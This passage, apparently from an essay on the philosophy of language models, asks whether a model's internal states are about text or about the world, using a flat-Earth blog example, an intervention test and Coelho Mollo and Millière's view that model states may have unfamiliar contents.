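| Continue the blog | Round | "flat" | Only the blog's claim |
| Continue the blog | Flat | "flat" | The blog's claim and the state |
| Answer a factual question | Round | "flat" | Only the answer |
| Answer a factual question | Flat | "flat" | The answer and the state |

If the state's only function is to predict text, it is correct in the second row, because the blog does continue with "flat". The state can therefore be false only if it has a function that depends on the world. A state with such a function can often be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model that sometimes makes things up can still have states about the world, as long as training selected those states for tracking it.

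An intervention could help distinguish these readings. If a model's state indicates "flat" in both tasks, a researcher could change it to "round". If the state tracks the Earth's shape, the model's answer to the factual question should change, but its continuation of the blog should not, because that depends on what the blogger believes. If the state tracks what text comes next, both outputs should change.

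A language model's states might not fit either description, "about text" or "about the world". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the states could have contents that match no human concept, because a model's training and standards of success differ so much from ours. For instance, a direction in the model's activations might group true statements with false ones that a well-informed writer would be likely to make. "True" would then be only the closest word we have for what the direction represents.
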